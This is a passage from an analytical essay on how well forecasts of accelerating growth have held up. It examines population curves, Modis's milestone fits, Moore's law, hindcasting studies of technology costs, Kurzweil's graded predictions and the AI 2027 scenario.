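But growth had stopped accelerating long before that. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) dates the peak in percentage growth to 1963, at over 2 percent a year, three years after the equation was published. The equation predicted growth of only about 1.6 percent for 1963, so the population was still rising faster than predicted. By 1987 the equation predicted 2.5 percent and the real rate was below 2, but the population was already far enough above the curve to stay there for several more years.

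Both follow-ups in *Science* therefore appeared when percentage growth had been falling for over a decade. Being on or ahead of schedule is poor evidence that the pace is still rising. The recent growth rate is much better evidence, and this also applies to AI forecasts that seem to be on track.

On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) uses UN projections to put the year's growth rate at 0.83 percent. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, so the change that von Foerster and his colleagues wanted happened. That change is a large part of why their curve failed.

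Yakovenko has repeated the exercise with modern data. He finds that the pace of population growth kept rising from 1700 to 2000, and that a hyperbola reaching infinity in 2030 fits this period well. Growth before 1700 followed a much slower curve. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

Yakovenko's own forecast shows how hard it is to predict where such a trend will stop. He fits a curve with a rounded peak to the recent data, which puts the maximum population at 8.23 billion in 2030. The UN's figures passed that level by the middle of 2026 and still show growth of about 70 million people a year. He used World Bank data, which run slightly lower, but the forecast will still be wrong if growth continues for decades.

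### Modis and his two curves

In 2002 Modis set two curves against each other, using the milestones that Kurzweil later borrowed. He fitted both an exponential and a bell-shaped logistic curve to the change per milestone, where half the wait means twice the change. Modis printed the dates that followed from each:

| Future milestone | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
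| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The curve is exponential in the number of milestones, not in calendar time. Change roughly doubles from one milestone to the next, so the gap between milestones roughly halves each time. This implies a milestone every six days by 2022, and infinitely many within another year. Extrapolating the halving gaps between ENIAC, Deep Blue and ChatGPT also predicts infinitely many milestones by a fixed date, but a later one.

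Twenty years after his first article, Modis concluded in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the logistic curve had done better than the exponential. The exponential trend implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018 (the first date differs by a year from his earlier table), and he had seen none. He took this as confirmation that the idea of a Singularity was unnecessary.

In 2025 Modis added AI to his list as a milestone dated 2023, and acknowledged that it had come ten years earlier than he had forecast. The previous milestone was in 1995, so the gap was 28 years. The exponential curve had implied a gap of 14 years and the logistic curve 38. The logistic curve was closer, but it underestimated the pace of progress.

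Twenty-eight years is also the shortest gap on his list. The two before it were 46 years each, so the observed gaps do not yet show milestones slowing down. The peak he sees comes from the fitted curve, because his method cannot be used to calculate how much change AI brings until the next milestone arrives, which he expects around 2050. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), Modis is more cautious than in some of his earlier work and calls it an open question whether the acceleration will continue.

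Someone who favours the exponential could dispute the verdict, because Modis both made the forecast and decides what counts as a milestone. His label for the 2023 milestone includes big data and social media as well as AI. He says he dates milestones by when society began to feel their impact. By that rule, social media belongs around 2008, when Facebook passed 100 million users, which is almost exactly the date of the exponential curve's first milestone. He has also changed what the next cluster contains. The milestone expected in 2033 originally combined AI with robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, but now that AI has its own date, he has moved bioengineering and nanotechnology to 2050.

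A generous list might include milestones at the exponential curve's predicted dates of 2008, 2015 and 2018, but no sensible list has a new one every few days from 2022 on. The exponential curve therefore failed no matter who picks the milestones, while the logistic curve's success depends on which ones Modis picked. Defining what counts as a milestone in advance would have avoided most of this argument.

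### Slowdowns that didn't come on time

Modis thinks that every natural exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, and he has forecast the end of several. One forecast that did very well was for AIDS's share of US deaths. He fitted a curve to data up to 1988, when many people feared unlimited growth, and the curve levelled off at 2.3 percent. The actual share stopped rising near that level by 1995, then fell as better drugs arrived.

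Modis's forecast for the internet did badly. In 2005 he expected the share of people online to stop rising at 72 percent in the United States, and to reach only 33 percent within ten years in countries outside the US and the European Union. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online, including well over 90 percent of Americans. He had allowed for a second wave of growth after a decade's pause, but forecasts are hard to prove wrong if another S-curve can always be added.

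Moore's law is the most famous example of steady exponential growth, though its doubling time has varied somewhat. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and the industry kept close to that for about four decades. People forecast its end many times. Modis recounts that in 1995 Moore expected five more generations of chips, and that he later put the end around 2015. Modis himself expected chips to improve less than eightfold from their 2012 level.

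Moore's law has slowed but not stopped. Nvidia's largest graphics processor had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012, and its successor in 2022 had 80 billion, an elevenfold increase. That is one doubling every 2.9 years, and part of the increase came from making the chip larger. Forecasts in 2012 that Moore's law would continue unchanged were too optimistic, but forecasts that it would reach a limit have so far been less accurate.

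### Testing many trends at once

Single cases like these can support almost any view of trends. A much better test applies the same forecasting rule to many technologies and counts all the results. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and several colleagues have done this twice.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), by Béla Nagy, Farmer and two co-authors, used the yearly costs and production of 62 technologies to test six forecasting formulas by hindcasting. For every suitable past year, they fitted each formula only to the data available at the time and compared its predictions with what happened later.

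Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially, so each doubling took about the same time. Errors grew steadily the further ahead the forecast reached.

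In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), Farmer and François Lafond worked out how large such errors should be. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*. A forecaster averages the past *m* yearly changes and extends that average *τ* years ahead. The forecast can be wrong for two reasons.

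New shocks keep arriving, and after *τ* years their combined variance is *K*²*τ*. The forecaster also doesn't know the true slope. An average of *m* past changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the resulting error gets larger every year, so after *τ* years it contributes *K*²*τ*²/*m*. Together,

variance of the error = *K*² (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

If costs typically deviate from their trend by 10 percent a year, a forecast would typically be too high or too low by the factors in the next table.

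| Years ahead | With 5 past changes | With 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

When a forecast extends as far ahead as its data go back, the two terms are equal, so not knowing the slope doubles the variance. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the slope accounts for most of the variance. The steeper AI trends began in 2024, so forecasts for 2029 already extend further ahead than the data go back.

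Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data for 53 technologies, using earlier values to forecast later ones. The actual errors were somewhat larger than the formula predicted, because a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. After they corrected for this and divided each error by its technology's usual variability, errors from very different technologies followed about the same distribution. A steady trend is thus a reasonable basis for a forecast if the forecast includes a range that widens quickly.

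Neither study supports the stronger form of premise 5, since none of their formulas has a rate of improvement that keeps rising. In *Superexponential long-term trends in information technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues looked for a rising rate in six long records of data storage, transmission and computing, five of which begin in the 19th century. In all six they could reject a constant doubling time, and doubling times that get shorter fitted better.

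This is the best evidence that a pace can keep rising for a long time in a field close to AI. But this kind of test would also reject a constant doubling time if the pace had changed only once, as Nordhaus found it did for the cost of computing in the 1940s. The paper questions whether such trends can last, and the cost of computing has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s.

### Forecasters who were graded

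Ray Kurzweil has made enough predictions for specific years that people can score his accuracy. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. He reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86 percent of them correct. Volunteers from the online forum LessWrong judged only about half of his predictions for 2009 correct.

Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that the same community graded 105 of his claims about 2019, judging 24 percent accurate and 67 percent false. But many of his failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about what would happen but expected it too soon.

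Kurzweil's forecasts assumed that progress in computing was accelerating. He wrote that the computing power a given sum could buy had once doubled every three years, later every two, and by about 2000 every year. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the human brain in 2019, which he estimated at 20 million billion calculations a second. A graphics card sold for roughly that price did about 13 trillion ordinary calculations a second, or around 100 trillion of the less precise kind used in AI. His forecast was therefore too high by a factor of at least 200.

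Ray Kurzweil may still win his best-known bet, made in 2002, that a machine would pass a demanding Turing test with two-hour interviews by 2029. Language models have already passed versions that last 5 and 15 minutes.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and progress speeds up enormously. The group later graded its own forecast and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. An update put the figure nearer 75 percent.

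In the scenario, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028. At 75 percent, it would arrive in about November 2027. These delays are only about 8 to 12 months because the original forecast covered such a short period.

The scenario's pace rises over time, so steady progress should fall further behind it. The figure instead rose from 65 to 75 percent, which fits with the recent signs of faster progress at Anthropic. This is weak evidence, though, because each figure averages several rough measures. The group also graded itself, as Modis and Kurzweil did, although it gave itself a lower mark than Kurzweil gave himself.

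### Which claims people remember

People are more likely to remember a forecast that failed in a striking way, which may make claims of a rising pace look worse than they were. The equation that reached infinity on a Friday the 13th still made the news 66 years later, while a duller forecast with the same error would have been forgotten. Selective memory helps the reputation of Moore's law, which became famous because it lasted. Few people could name a chip technology from the 1960s whose costs stopped falling.

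Nobody seems to have collected claims of a rising pace the way Nagy, Farmer and their colleagues collected cost trends. The claims by Adams, von Foerster and Modis are famous, but three cases are too few to estimate how often such claims fail. The LessWrong reviews were thorough, but they covered a single book by one forecaster. AI Impacts collected 38 trends, but its researchers were looking for sudden jumps, so the collection can't show how often trends continue.

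The two hindcasting studies come closest to a systematic sample, but they overrepresent successful technologies. A technology needs years of published costs to enter such a database, which excludes most failures. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because they showed no clear improvement. The studies' results therefore apply to technologies that, like AI, have already been improving for some time. For these, it is reasonable to expect the recent rate of improvement to continue for about as long as the data go back. Expecting the rate itself to keep rising needs a separate argument, such as measurements showing that better AI speeds up AI research.
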